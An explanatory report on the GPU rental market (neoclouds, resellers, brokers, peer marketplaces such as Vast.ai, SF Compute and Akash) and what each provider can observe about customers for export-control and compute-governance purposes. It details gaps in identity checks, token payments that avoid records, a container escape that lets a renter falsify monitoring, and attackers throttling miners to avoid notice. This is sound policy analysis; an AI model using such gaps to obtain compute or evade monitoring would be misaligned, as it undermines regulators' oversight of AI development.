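# GPU rental through small clouds, brokers and peer marketplaces, and what it means for compute governance

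## Who rents out GPUs, and who can see the customer

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that carries out many calculations at once. Developers train and run nearly all large AI models on GPUs or similar chips, which many rent instead of buying. The customer gets remote access to a machine in somebody else's building and pays by the hour or signs a contract for months or years. The best-known sellers are the hyperscalers, which are very large general clouds such as Amazon's AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud. Hundreds of smaller companies also rent out GPUs. Some run tens of thousands of them, some run a rack or two, and some own no machines.

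Governments take an interest in this market because AI chips, unlike software, are physical, expensive and countable. Compute governance is the use of control over AI chips and computing power to oversee or limit AI development and use. Its main instrument so far is the US export control on AI chips, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces. BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs up to about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. BIS's rule of October 2023 set the main threshold at 4,800, so nobody may sell an H100 to China without a US licence. Licence requirements also cover the rest of Country Group D:5, the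 US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes Russia, Iran and North Korea.

Restricted chips still reach China. In October 2026 Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000* listed a Beijing buyer bidding 88,000 yuan a month per server for 16 to 32 H100 servers. At eight GPUs per server, that is about 15 yuan, or a little over two dollars, per GPU-hour. The listing is a bid and gives no origin for the machines, but a daily price review for H100 rentals in several Chinese regions would make little sense if there were no H100s to rent there.

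Renting poses a separate problem, because a company in China can use an H100 in another country without any chip crossing a border. Since 19 November 2026, BIS has required licences for the larger rentals of this kind. The natural remedy is a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which banks have used for decades. The seller verifies who a customer is, who owns it and, in stricter forms, what it will do with the service. But somebody has to carry out the checks, and the several hundred providers that could do so vary widely in size and competence. More providers could mean more places to enforce the rules, or more gaps in enforcement.

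### Kinds of provider

A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out GPUs for AI. CoreWeave is the standard example, and was the only GPU cloud to receive the top grade in *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), a set of ratings from the research firm SemiAnalysis. A reseller rents or buys capacity from an operator, the company that runs the machines, and sells it under its own name. Nvidia has done this under the brand DGX Cloud, selling time on servers inside other companies' clouds. Nanos and colleagues found one such server, with older A100 GPUs, offered through Azure at $23,360 a month, or about $4 per GPU-hour, and called it the worst price they had ever seen.

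A broker matches customers with an operator's capacity for a fee and usually holds no hardware. Ornn, a startup broker covered in Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*, finds capacity at neoclouds and data centres for young companies willing to pay for short contracts. On a peer marketplace such as Vast.ai, independent owners, called hosts, list their machines for strangers to rent, and the platform handles the matching and payout.

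Spot capacity is a way of selling, not a kind of company. The seller rents out machines for short periods at a changing price, and can often take them back when a better-paying customer turns up. Spot capacity is usually cheaper, but in early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for a single B200, a newer Nvidia GPU, on AWS's spot market.

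The categories overlap. Burch and Margulies (2026) report in *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won't Survive The AI Boom* that some large neoclouds, when short of capacity, resell that of small ones under their own brand. Hyperscalers buy a neocloud's whole output and resell it to an AI lab, and the neocloud can then borrow on the strength of the hyperscaler's credit rating. SemiAnalysis also heard of renters who divide up their clusters and sublet the pieces.

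Customers often cannot tell which kind of seller they are renting from. Nanos and colleagues looked up who owned the public internet addresses of the machines they had rented, and at a number of smaller providers the owner was Oracle, CoreWeave or AWS. For governance, it matters more whether the company with the machines can identify the customer. If the small provider is a reseller, that company may know the provider's name but nothing about the person using the machines.

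### How many there are, and how much they hold

SemiAnalysis listed 124 providers in its first study in October 2024, 169 in March 2025 and 209 in November 2025, and had rated 84 of them by then. Its April 2026 update, *ClusterMAX™ 2.1*, added a few ratings but gave no new total. viabandwidth's *State of GPU Cloud* (2026) listed 588 companies in July 2026. Most of the difference is probably due to broader inclusion criteria, since the 588 include 201 general-purpose clouds that also rent out GPUs. viabandwidth is a commercial directory that sells sponsorship of its reports.

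The directory classes 375 of its 588 companies as direct operators, 76 as resellers and 32 as marketplaces, and leaves 105 unclassified. Resellers and marketplaces make up 18% of the list, or 36% if all the unclassified companies are counted with them. viabandwidth overstates the matter in its headline claim that only 157 companies run their own network and the other 431 sell capacity that sits "somewhere else". The 431 include 218 companies that the same report counts as direct operators, since a company can own its servers and lease its internet addresses.

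A few providers appear to hold most of the rented GPUs, so the number of companies is a poor guide to where the GPUs are. When SemiAnalysis published its first ratings in March 2025, it estimated that the 26 providers it rated made up 90% of the rental market by number of GPUs. In November 2025 it rated 84 providers and put the figure at 95%. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* similarly reports more than 100 neoclouds worldwide and 10 to 15 at meaningful scale in the United States. The coverage figures are SemiAnalysis's estimates of its own reach, and they include the hyperscalers. If the 95% estimate is right, the 125 companies that SemiAnalysis tracked but did not rate, together with any it had not found, hold about 5% of rented GPUs.

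A five per cent market share may still be a lot of chips. For illustration, if providers worldwide rented out a million GPUs, five per cent would be 50,000. At the other end of the market, one long contract with an AI lab can cover 50 to 100 megawatts, which SemiAnalysis converts to roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. A regulator could cover most of the compute by dealing with about two dozen firms, but covering every provider would mean dealing with hundreds more.

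### Why the small providers exist

The first reason is scarcity. McKinsey argues that hyperscalers took most of the advanced chips, which left startups and research groups looking elsewhere. It also argues that chip producers wanted more customers than a few giants, so they supported new clouds with chip allocations, finance and sometimes their own orders. By June 2026 the shortage had shifted from chips to buildings with power and cooling. According to Burch and Margulies, anybody could order servers with Nvidia's B300 for a down payment of 10 to 20% and have them in 8 to 16 weeks.

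That shortage favours people who already have a little of both. Hyperscalers want sites of 100 megawatts or more, but a small operator can use a waste-to-energy plant with two megawatts to spare, which at SemiAnalysis's ratio would power nearly 1,000 GB300s. Former crypto miners already had large power contracts and halls they could refit, and Crusoe, now a well-rated neocloud, began in bitcoin mining. Demand also comes from customers who must keep data inside one country; viabandwidth lists 80 sovereign and regional clouds. Burch and Margulies also mention entrants from unrelated industries, such as the shoemaker Allbirds, a whiskey importer and a television production company.

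Debt pays for much of this, and it affects which customers each provider gets. GPUs lose value too fast to be good collateral, so lenders rely on the rental contracts and the credit of the customers who signed them. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that in July 2026 the neocloud Nebius borrowed about $775 million against its installed GPUs and its customers' contracted payments. Well-known buyers therefore go to large providers, which can borrow cheaply because of those buyers' reputations. Burch and Margulies put the going interest rate at 9% for established neoclouds and 11% or more for newcomers, and say that smaller, less creditworthy buyers end up with small providers because nobody else will serve them. Margulies runs a company in this business and Contrary, the publisher, is an investment firm, so their forecasts deserve some caution,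 but this division of customers follows from how the loans work.

A lender that studies the end customer is in effect doing part of a know-your-customer (KYC) check. Lenders do this for big contracts, but not for obscure customers with short ones. According to McKinsey, an operator's returns vanish if its machines are busy less than 80% of the time, so a small provider with empty racks has a good reason not to turn customers away.

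Rental prices show how strong that pressure has been. They fell through most of 2025. The price history that accompanies SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the middle half of one-year H100 contracts at $1.80 to $2.10 per GPU-hour at the start of the year and $1.45 to $1.95 in October. Then demand for AI coding tools, video generation and open models pushed prices back up. By March 2026 the range was $2.00 to $2.70, and its midpoint had risen almost 40% in five months, from $1.70 to $2.35. On-demand H100s, which customers rent at a posted price with no commitment, had sold out in February. When SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none available.

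Prices kept climbing into the autumn. Nebius raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, and Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cited Ornn data that put the rise in H100 rents since January at 35%. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) found a median posted price in early November of $3.92 on demand and $3.26 for reserved capacity. Posted prices run well above negotiated ones, so the $3.92 figure does not continue the contract price series. A provider with more demand than it can serve can refuse a doubtful customer more easily than a provider with idle machines could in the autumn of 2025.

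Small rentals are still cheap enough to put on a company credit card. Eight H100s for a week cost about $5,300 at Sarı's on-demand median, and spot prices for GPUs of that generation are about 46% lower.

### What each link in the chain can observe

Nvidia designs the chips and contract manufacturers produce them. A server maker such as Dell builds them into machines, usually with eight GPUs each. An operator buys the machines, puts them in a data centre, often somebody else's, and rents them out directly or through a reseller, broker or marketplace. The table shows what each of these companies can ordinarily observe, based on who signs which contract and who controls which software. A given company may collect less than it could.

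| Link | Buyer's identity | Payment | Location of the chips | Power draw | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Server makers and large clouds, rarely the renter | For chips | Declared destination | No | No |
| Server maker | The operator, or whoever orders for it | For servers | Delivery address, later service visits | No | No |
| Data-centre owner | The operator, as tenant | Rent and electricity | Exact | Metered | Only the pattern of power use |
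| Operator | Its direct customer, who may be a reseller | From that customer | Exact | Per server, often per GPU | Little on bare metal, more on managed machines |
| Reseller | Its own customer | From that customer | What the operator tells it | Only if the operator shares readings | Depends on the software it adds |
| Broker | Both sides at signing | The deal price or its own fee | What the contract states | No | What the buyer chooses to tell |
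| Peer marketplace | Account details of host and renter | Both sides | The host's claim and the machine's internet address | Readings from software on the host | Some, through the same software |
| User | The seller, by its trading name | Its own bill | What the internet address suggests | GPU readings | Everything |

When GPUs are rented through a middleman, one company knows the customer and another can observe the machines. Suppose that 512 H100s run at full power for six weeks. The operator can see the heavy, continuous use, but it invoices a reseller. The reseller knows the name of the company that pays but can't see the machines. A regulator would want both pieces of information, and neither company has both unless their contract requires them to share. Adding a second reseller makes the problem worse.

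The companies at the top of the supply chain are few and easy to regulate, but they lose track of the chips early. Nvidia, for example, knows where a server maker said the machines would go, but ordinarily can't see who logs in to them two years later.

### Bare metal, virtual machines and containers

How much an operator can see of a customer's work depends on how it divides up its machines. In a bare-metal rental, the customer gets a whole server, with no provider software between them and the machine. The customer installs or at least controls the operating system, and owns the programs, data and logs. The operator can still measure electricity use and temperature through a small management computer on each server's board, which works independently of the rest of the server. CoreWeave and Oracle, which both favour bare metal, also move networking, storage and security onto a separate processor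 in the server, as Nanos and colleagues explain. Whoever controls that processor can see how much data goes in and out and to which addresses, but not the content if the customer encrypts it.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer. The provider runs software called a hypervisor on the real server, and the customer's operating system runs on top of it. Nebius and Crusoe rent out machines this way. The hypervisor can start, stop and copy the customer's machine, including the contents of its memory, so the provider could in principle inspect what the customer is running. The provider's contracts usually forbid this, and Nvidia's H100 has an encrypted mode that lets a customer prevent it.

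A container separates the customer from the host machine even less. It packages one program with the files it needs and shares the host's operating system, so whoever administers the host can list the running programs and read the files. Peer marketplaces mostly sell containers, since a provider can offer one without giving a stranger the whole machine.

On top of any of these, an operator may run the cluster for the customer, using a scheduler that assigns jobs to machines. Slurm, a widely used scheduler, keeps a database of who ran what. The monitoring tools that Nanos and colleagues expect of a good provider show how busy each GPU is, how much data moves between GPUs and how heavily the circuits for AI arithmetic are used. The provider can use that last reading to estimate operations per second, then multiply by time and the number of GPUs to get the total in FLOP (single arithmetic operations),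 the usual measure of a training run's size. It can do this without reading the customer's code, but the readings don't show what the model is for.

The trade is moving towards bare metal, the form of rental that shows the operator least about what the customer is running. Burch and Margulies call it the most popular way to buy compute, because AI companies would rather bring their own software than pay for someone else's, and McKinsey calls it the dominant model among neoclouds. The largest contracts are also very often bare metal, but in those the operator knows its customer well, having negotiated for months with a famous lab. On a peer marketplace, the software could reveal a fair amount about the job, but the customer may have given little more than an email address and a card number.

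A provider that can see into a container may still be unable to control it. In 2025 the security firm Wiz found a flaw in Nvidia's container software that let a three-line script break out of its container and take over the host machine. Nanos and colleagues tried the exploit on the clouds they were rating, and it worked at more than a dozen of them. A customer who took over a machine this way could read other customers' data on it and switch off or falsify any monitoring it ran.

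## A rental on a peer marketplace, from listing to payment

Vast.ai, a Californian company, runs a peer marketplace and publishes its instructions to both hosts and renters, so an outsider can follow a rental almost from start to finish. Its hosts range from people with one gaming PC to professional data centres. In *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*, the company claims more than 120,000 customers and more than 10,000 listings. There are probably fewer machines than listings, because a host with eight GPUs can offer them together or in smaller groups.

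Suppose that a small firm owns one server with eight H100s, and that a research group wants all eight for two days.

### Listing the machine

The firm opens a hosting account, separate from any account it uses to rent, and accepts the hosting agreement online. It installs a server edition of Ubuntu (a common version of Linux) and Nvidia's drivers, and opens a range of network ports to the internet. Then it installs Vast.ai's software, which runs in the background and connects the server to the marketplace. The published steps don't require an ordinary host to provide a passport or a company registration.

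Next the firm sets an hourly price per GPU, prices for storage and internet traffic, the lowest bid it will accept and the date the offer expires. It also sets the minimum number of GPUs a customer can rent, choosing eight so that nobody can rent only part of the server. The manual for the listing command, *vastai list machine*, gives a default storage price of $0.10 per gigabyte per month. If the firm asks $2.50 per GPU-hour, the whole server costs $20 an hour.

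Once a renter accepts the offer, its terms are fixed. The firm can raise its price only for later customers, and it has promised to keep the server running until the end date. It also has to keep the hardware cool, powered, connected and patched, since Vast.ai does not help hosts repair their machines. Vast.ai handles billing, scheduling, customer support and finding customers.

### What "verified" means

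Vast.ai marks each machine as verified or unverified. The firm can check whether its server is ready by running the test in *How to Self-Test*, which simulates real workloads. *Verification Stages* sets out the minimum requirements. The server's ordinary memory must be at least 95% of the combined memory of its GPUs, or 608 gigabytes for eight H100s with 80 gigabytes each. The server also needs a public internet address and up-to-date security patches, and the firm may not use it for anything else, such as gaming or mining cryptocurrency.

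A machine that meets the minimum is eligible for verification but may not get it. According to *Understanding Verification*, Vast.ai's software weighs reliability, the quality of the hardware and network, the score on a benchmark called DLPerf, and supply and demand. A new machine starts with a reliability score of 60% and typically reaches 90% within a few days. A good machine can stay unverified because few people want to rent its type of GPU. The firm should do well on supply and demand, since Vast.ai gives priority to H100s and newer data-centre chips.

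None of the four criteria concerns the owner, so a smuggled H100 would pass as easily as one bought from Dell. The research group knows that a verified machine works and that people want to rent it, but not who owns it or how the owner got the chips.

The rules also suggest what can go wrong with hosts. A host could list eight GPUs and later take two out, or run a mining program in the background that slows the renter's job. A worn-out drive can prevent containers from starting while the machine still reports that it is healthy. Vast.ai therefore keeps testing machines after verification. If a host removes GPUs or memory, or the software detects an error, the machine loses its verified status. After an error, it can regain that status once the host fixes the fault. In the meantime, it still appears in search results as unverified, so the host mostly just loses business. A skilled host might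 be able to feed false readings to the monitoring software, which runs on the host's own computer, but it would be harder to hide a problem from a renter whose training job runs at half the expected speed.

Vast.ai checks who owns the machines when a host applies for its data-centre label. The requirements in *Datacenter Status* include at least five servers, a registered business, a government-issued ID for each owner, and a contract or invoice that ties the business to the building. Vast.ai says in *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance* that it also records these hosts' ownership structure and source of funds. This is a fairly serious know-your-customer check, but Vast.ai applies it to hosts, not renters. Its purpose is to reassure renters, who will pay more for a machine in a proper facility. The label also moves the host's offers up the search results.

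Vast.ai is inconsistent about whether the label requires a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. *Datacenter Status* makes the certificate a condition, but Vast.ai says on its application page, *Become a Certified Data Center*, that such certificates are "not strictly required". The firm in the example has only one server, so it would not ordinarily qualify either way, and the research group would be renting from an ordinary host.

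### Search, price and the interruptible bid

The research group can rent once it has opened an account, confirmed an email address and added credit by card, or in cryptocurrency through BitPay or Crypto.com. The sign-up guide mentions no identity document and no question about how the group plans to use the machine. Vast.ai keeps a history of the internet addresses from which each account connects, according to the index of *Vast.ai Documentation*. The index also describes a command for transferring credit between users' accounts, so the person who paid for a rental may not be the person who used the GPUs.

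Search results show each offer's GPUs, price, location, maximum duration, benchmark score and reliability score. The default view shows only a small part of the listings, ordered by several ranking factors and some randomness. Renters can filter the results, for example to show only data-centre hosts. *Vast.ai*, a review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for SemiAnalysis, found that the marketplace gave the host's country but not its name. Their first test machine was in Czechia, and they had to look up its internet address to guess at the company behind it. Vast.ai gives hosts ID numbers, so a renter can return to a host that worked well, or avoid one that did not, without learning who it is.

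The group can rent in three ways. On-demand rental costs the full $20 an hour and can last until the end date. Reserved rental is the same, with a discount for paying in advance. Interruptible rental is the cheapest and works by bidding. If the group bids $12 an hour and another renter then bids $14, Vast.ai pauses the group's job and starts the other renter's. The group can raise its bid or wait. While it waits, its files stay on the server's disk and it keeps paying for storage. If a third customer pays the on-demand price, both bidders have to wait.

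This suits work that can stop and restart, such as a training run that saves its progress every few minutes. It also makes a renter's activity harder to follow, because when a job moves from host to host as prices change, each host sees only part of the job. Vast.ai, which handles all the bids, is the only company with the whole record.

### Inside the container

Like other peer marketplaces, Vast.ai mostly rents out containers. These containers are "unprivileged", so a program with full control inside one does not have administrator rights over the server. The server's operating system limits how much of the machine each container can use. It also gives each container its own view of files, running programs and network connections, so two renters on the same server should be unable to see each other's work. Vast.ai now offers some virtual machines too, and hosts who support them are more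 likely to get verified.

A container protects the host from the renter and renters from one another, but it doesn't stop the host from reading the renter's files. Vast.ai argues in *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance* that hosts have little incentive to do so, because verified status takes time to build, a scandal would ruin it, and finding valuable data among strangers' files is expensive. This is plausible for a host with a steady income, but less persuasive for somebody who lists a machine to steal data. Vast.ai itself advises customers with sensitive work to encrypt their files and use only data-centre hosts.

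The host can learn a good deal about the job but very little about who is renting. Renters connect directly to the server, so the firm can see the group's internet address, or that of a relay if the group uses one. The marketplace doesn't give the firm a name, and Vast.ai has no established way for hosts to message renters. Yet Vast.ai describes the rental contract as an agreement between renter and host, even though neither knows who the other is.

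The renter has a second contract, with Vast.ai Inc., through terms of service that include a Data Processing Agreement. Vast.ai can in practice cut a customer off, because it controls the account, the credit and the software that starts and stops containers. The host could shut down its own server, but that would break the rental contract and lower its reliability score. A host that suspects a renter of something illegal therefore has a financial reason to leave the job running unless it can persuade Vast.ai to act.

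### Who gets paid, and who keeps the records

Vast.ai charges by the second while the container runs, and for storage as long as the container exists. Two days at $20 an hour come to $960 before storage. *For Neoclouds*, Vast.ai's page for small clouds with spare capacity, lists the host's share of revenue as 75%. At that rate, the host would get $720 and Vast.ai $240.

The firm waits about two weeks for its first payout, which arrives through PayPal, Stripe or Wise. An ordinary host is most likely to have to identify itself at this point. Stripe, for example, holds the name, address and tax number of US hosts so that it can issue tax forms. According to Vast.ai's *Guide to Taxes* for hosts, the company itself collects tax details only from US hosts who use Wise, and it provides no tax documents to hosts abroad. An investigator who wanted to know who owns a server on Vast.ai would often learn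 more from a payment company than from the marketplace. The same is true of renters, because the card company or cryptocurrency processor may hold the only name that anybody has checked.

The firm's server is also about the largest machine a stranger can rent this way. Nanos and colleagues pointed out that a container-only service rules out the standard tools for running one job across many servers. Vast.ai offers larger clusters by request, but the reviewers had not been able to try one. Anyone who wants more than eight linked GPUs therefore has to talk to the company first, and Vast.ai can then ask who they are and what they want.

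### An exchange for cluster time

SF Compute, a San Francisco company, sells blocks of GPU time roughly as a stock exchange sells shares. The smallest unit is one node, a server with eight GPUs, for a stated period. A buyer's order specifies the number of nodes, the start time, the duration and the highest price the buyer will pay. A seller states the lowest price it will take, and software matches the two. SF Compute's *Orders* gives an example in which a buyer offers up to $18 for one node for one hour and gets it for $15.

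Customers can also resell time they no longer need. Someone who reserved 16 nodes for a month and finished in three weeks can offer the last week for sale. When someone buys it, the seller's jobs on those nodes stop and the seller receives credit, minus a fee. SF Compute says its customers recover 25% of their spending on average by reselling. If that is accurate, resale is a routine part of the market.

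SF Compute limits how much guaranteed time each account can hold, but it recently added "callable reservations", which let a buyer exceed the limit. The buyer must leave the extra nodes on sale at up to one and a half times the highest price it was willing to pay. If another customer accepts, the buyer gets up to a minute's warning before its jobs stop. The limit is therefore only a partial control on who holds large amounts of compute. It prevents one customer from shutting others out of the market, but a customer whose work can survive interruption may use more than its limit until someone else buys the extra nodes.

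The customer contracts with San Francisco Compute Trading Company LLC, not with the owner of the hardware. SF Compute's *Terms of Service* (2025) require the customer, and each person who will use a company's account, to submit an application and complete an onboarding process. The customer must also declare that it is not based in an embargoed country such as Iran or North Korea, or in Russia, Belarus or Venezuela, and that it is not on a US list of restricted parties. China is not among the countries named, so a Chinese company on none of those lists could truthfully make the declaration. The terms separately limit the service to what US export rules permit, and those rules have since become stricter. SF Compute does not guarantee its customers' identity to anyone else on the market.

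Both SF Compute and its suppliers may suspend a customer they reasonably believe has broken the terms, but a supplier may not know who that customer is. According to SF Compute's *Orderbook*, the public record of orders and trades never identifies the participants. Knowing who the users are matters most when customers resell their time. If a customer of an ordinary cloud sublets its servers, the cloud may not find out. SF Compute's terms allow customers to resell access only through its own market, so each new user should have an account with the company. An exchange with that rule and a strict onboarding process could track resold compute better than a chain of resellers would.

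Computable, one of SF Compute's imitators, advertises a sealed-bid auction of H100 nodes by the week, from August to the following January, with a standing offer to buy back unused time (*Buy GPU hours for the exact weeks you need*, 2026).

### One account for many clouds

An aggregator resells capacity from many clouds, so the customer opens one account and the aggregator finds a cloud with free GPUs. Nexithon Technologies' *Hyperbolic's $30M Bet That GPU Capacity Becomes a Traded Market* (2026) reports that Hyperbolic was working with about 30 neoclouds in October 2026 and had just raised $30 million. Hyperbolic's Jasper Zhang told CNBC that about 250,000 developers used the platform and that roughly $200 million of GPU capacity connected to its software each year. These are the company's own numbers. If the $200 million is rental value, it would pay for about 7,600 GPUs running all year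 at $3 per GPU-hour.

The attraction for customers is that they don't have to negotiate with several clouds, each with its own hardware, network and minimum contract. In June Hyperbolic launched Forge, which adds a common software layer for setup and networking to bare-metal clusters from different suppliers. Even with thirty clouds to choose from, a customer who needs fast links between all the GPUs in a cluster can still rent only as many as a single supplier has free.

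Usually the customer signs with the aggregator, and the aggregator orders from the cloud. How much the cloud learns about the customer depends on its contract with the aggregator. Under the *Reseller Agreement* that the GPU cloud GMI Cloud uses as its standard contract, the reseller deals with the end customer, but GMI Cloud can cancel any order that fails its credit and compliance checks. The agreement also sets a special price for sales opportunities that the reseller has registered. In most industries, registering a deal means telling the supplier who the buyer is. If that holds here, GMI Cloud would learn some end customers' names before it delivered anything. It would collect them for a commercial reason, to keep two resellers from undercutting each other for the same buyer.

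Either the cloud or the aggregator can stop the work. If the cloud removes the customer, the aggregator could place that customer with another supplier the same afternoon. The aggregator can close the customer's account, which ends the customer's access through it to all thirty clouds.

### Payment in tokens

Some marketplaces, such as the small network AITECH, pay hosts in tokens, which are digital coins that people can hold and transfer without a bank. AITECH's *Hosting Machine* tells owners to check the minimum requirements, run a set of installation commands and restart the machine, which then appears on the platform as unlisted. The owner earns tokens each time somebody rents the machine. Up to this point the process closely resembles Vast.ai's.

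Vast.ai pays hosts through PayPal, Stripe or Wise, which have their own legal reasons to know who the host is. A token payment, by contrast, can go straight to a digital wallet, which anybody can create without giving a name. The host may then face an identity check only when it exchanges the tokens for ordinary money, perhaps months later and in another country. If renters pay in tokens as well, neither side of the rental leaves the kind of record an investigator could request from a card company.

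AITECH still runs the platform, so it can remove a listing or close an account. Other token networks record the rental on a public ledger, and no company controls the accounts. On these networks, the customer's agreement is directly with the hardware owner, and only the owner can reliably cut the customer off. The owner can see the container and the wallet that paid for it, but doesn't have to know whose wallet it is.

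## How small providers write and enforce their terms of use

Even a provider that knows a renter only as a digital wallet can make that renter agree to an acceptable-use policy, the part of its terms that lists what customers may not do with rented machines. Small providers seem to have adapted much of their policies from web hosting. TensorDock's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024), which applies to both hosts and renters on a GPU marketplace, bans open mail relays, pyramid schemes and Tor exit nodes (the last link in a network for anonymous browsing). RunPod, which rents out GPUs in data centres and on independent hosts' machines, bars content involving alcohol, games of chance and pornography, and separately bans viruses. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, quotes these two rules in *Prohibited Content Categories in Service* (2026) and *Prohibition on Uploading Malware or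 Spam*, respectively.

These rules mostly concern what a server publishes or sends out, and a training run doesn't have to send anything out until it ends. Neither TensorDock's policy nor SF Compute's has a clause about the size of a training run or what the finished model can do. SF Compute's policy forbids "unlawful, fraudulent, offensive or obscene activity". A customer who trained a dangerous model would probably break either policy only if the work was already illegal or the provider chose to call it offensive.

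The table compares four providers. One is Akash, a network on which renters pay hosts in tokens. Its entry draws mainly on the Homenode terms (2026) of Overclock Labs, the company behind Akash. Those terms bind people who list gaming GPUs.

| Provider and date of terms | Forbidden uses | Sanctions clause | Identity and payment | Inspection, suspension and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RunPod, 24 March 2026 | Illegal drugs, alcohol, gambling, pornography, malware | Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria, three regions of Ukraine, Venezuela's government, listed parties | User's own declaration on sanctions; card or cryptocurrency | May close accounts and bars suspended users from returning; disputes go to arbitration |
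| SF Compute, 18 November 2025 | Unlawful or obscene activity, malicious code, mining, market manipulation | Embargoed countries, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela, listed parties | Application and onboarding; card or prepaid balance | May monitor customer data and suspend at once; disputes go to arbitration |
| TensorDock, 27 June 2024 | Malware, hacking, fraud, abuse images, spam, unapproved mining | None in this policy, only a general duty to obey the law | Forbids concealing identity; the policy does not cover payment | May intercept data and suspend; staff review appeals |
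| Akash Homenode, 18 February 2026 | Illegal activity, malware, security probing, harm to minors | Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria, parts of Ukraine, other places under US Treasury sanctions | Hosts give name, email and wallet; renters use a card or wallet | May review content and suspend; disputes go to arbitration |

The sanctions clauses of RunPod and Akash, like SF Compute's, don't name China. RunPod's clause, which ConductAtlas' *Export Controls and Sanctions Compliance* reproduces in full, comes closest to covering it because it extends to any country that "becomes subject to" a US embargo, but China isn't among the countries it lists as embargoed. The lists follow Treasury sanctions, which forbid almost all business with a country, whereas the chip controls depend on the chip, the customer and the use. Using the sanctions lists was reasonable while a Chinese company could lawfully rent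 most GPUs abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a provider that needs to know whether a large customer has a Chinese parent can't find out from the embargo declaration.

The RunPod clause also excludes any customer owned or controlled, even indirectly, by a person in an embargoed country. A bank would check this by asking for ownership records, but a provider that has only an email address and a card number has to take the customer's word for it.

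### Payment as an identity check

Many small providers rely on the payment company to identify customers. Vultr, a general cloud that also rents out GPUs, tells customers in *Why do I need to enter a payment method* that a valid payment method "verifies your identity". It accepts cards, PayPal, Alipay and, through the processor BitPay, digital currencies. Banks have usually checked the cardholder's identity, but a thief can use a stolen card number, and people can open a digital currency wallet without giving a name.

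Akash asks new users for a card "for identity verification only (prevents abuse)", according to its *Getting Started*, and gives them $1 of free credit, or $100 according to another Akash page. It advertises "No KYC, permissionless" to customers who bring their own wallet. Akash therefore checks people who want free credit more closely than wallet customers who spend thousands of dollars. This makes commercial sense, since free trials cost Akash money and paid rentals don't. But it also suggests that the check is meant to protect the company from losses, and customers who pay in full can do harm too.

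Fast provisioning leaves little time for more thorough checks. Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *Hyperbolic* that the aggregator accepts cryptocurrency, bank transfers and cards, and that a new H100 was ready for them in under 25 seconds, too quickly for anyone at Hyperbolic to have reviewed the order by hand. A provider could still review the account before an order, but if it doesn't, it may not look closely at the customer until someone complains.

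### Documented misuse

Small providers ban cryptocurrency mining more consistently than any other use. Lambda, a neocloud, did not allow it in July 2025, and SF Compute forbids it outright. TensorDock requires written permission, as does Fluidstack's undated *Acceptable Use* policy. GPUhub's *Anti Mining Agreement* forbids software "capable of mining". Taken literally, that wording would rule out most programming languages.

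Cryptocurrency mining is legal in most countries, but a ban on it gives the provider grounds to act on likely fraud before the card company reverses the payment. Coins mined on a rented GPU are normally worth much less than the rent, so a person who mines on one is probably spending somebody else's money, through a stolen card, a hijacked account or a bill they don't intend to pay.

In 2021 Charles Parks opened accounts with two large cloud companies under several personal and business names, and persuaded them to give him more computing power and let him pay later. He used more than $3.5 million of computing to mine just under $1 million in cryptocurrency. When the companies asked about his unusual usage and unpaid bills, he put them off. The US Justice Department prosecuted him. He pleaded guilty in December 2024, and a New York court sentenced him to a year and a day in prison in August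 2025. A provider that takes payment in advance, as SF Compute does from customers without a card, would have avoided most of the loss without knowing who Parks was.

Thieves can also take over machines that honest customers have rented. Google examined 50 recently hijacked machines on its cloud in 2021 and found mining software on 86% of them. The security firm Sysdig estimated in 2022 that one gang cost its victims about $53 in cloud bills for every dollar it mined. In November 2025 another security firm, Oligo, described an attack on AI clusters managed with Ray, an open-source program that spreads work across many machines. Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers open to the internet, though this is not a count of hijacked servers. The attackers limited their software to about 60% of processor capacity so that the owners would be less likely to notice it.

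There is much less evidence about password cracking. GPUs do it well because they can try huge numbers of guesses at once. In 2010 the security researcher Thomas Roth rented a GPU server from Amazon and recovered 14 short passwords in 49 minutes, for about two dollars. Security testers do the same work lawfully for clients, so the activity alone isn't proof of a crime. No court or security firm appears to have estimated how much criminal cracking is done on rented GPUs.

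The best-documented case of illicit image generation in a cloud involved access to a hosted model. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen keys to reach image models on Azure, then sold that access to people who made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Renting a GPU and installing an open model would avoid the model company's filters. But many open image models run on a good gaming PC, so an offender may not need to rent anything, and there is no reliable count of those who do.

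Nearly all the figures here come from very large clouds or from firms that sell protection against the attacks they describe. These figures show that the misuse happens, but not whether it is more common at small providers.

### What an abuse desk can find out

An abuse desk is the person or team that handles complaints about a provider's customers. At a small company, it may be one engineer with a shared mailbox. Complaints come from companies under attack, copyright owners, card companies and hotlines for child abuse images. Someone reporting an attack looks up the internet address it came from in a public registry and writes to the contact listed there, typically giving the address and a time.

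Abuse complaints about an IP address go to whoever holds that block of addresses. For a small provider, this may be Oracle or AWS, which has to forward the complaint to its customer. That customer may be a reseller that has to forward it again. On a peer marketplace, several renters may also share one server and one address. Without the port number from the complaint and a log of which container was using that port, the abuse desk may not be able to tell which renter was responsible.

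In July 2026, RunPod changed the email addresses in nine places in its terms, including the one for abuse reports, according to ConductAtlas' *RunPod Terms of Service* (2026). Anyone working from a saved copy might write to the wrong address.

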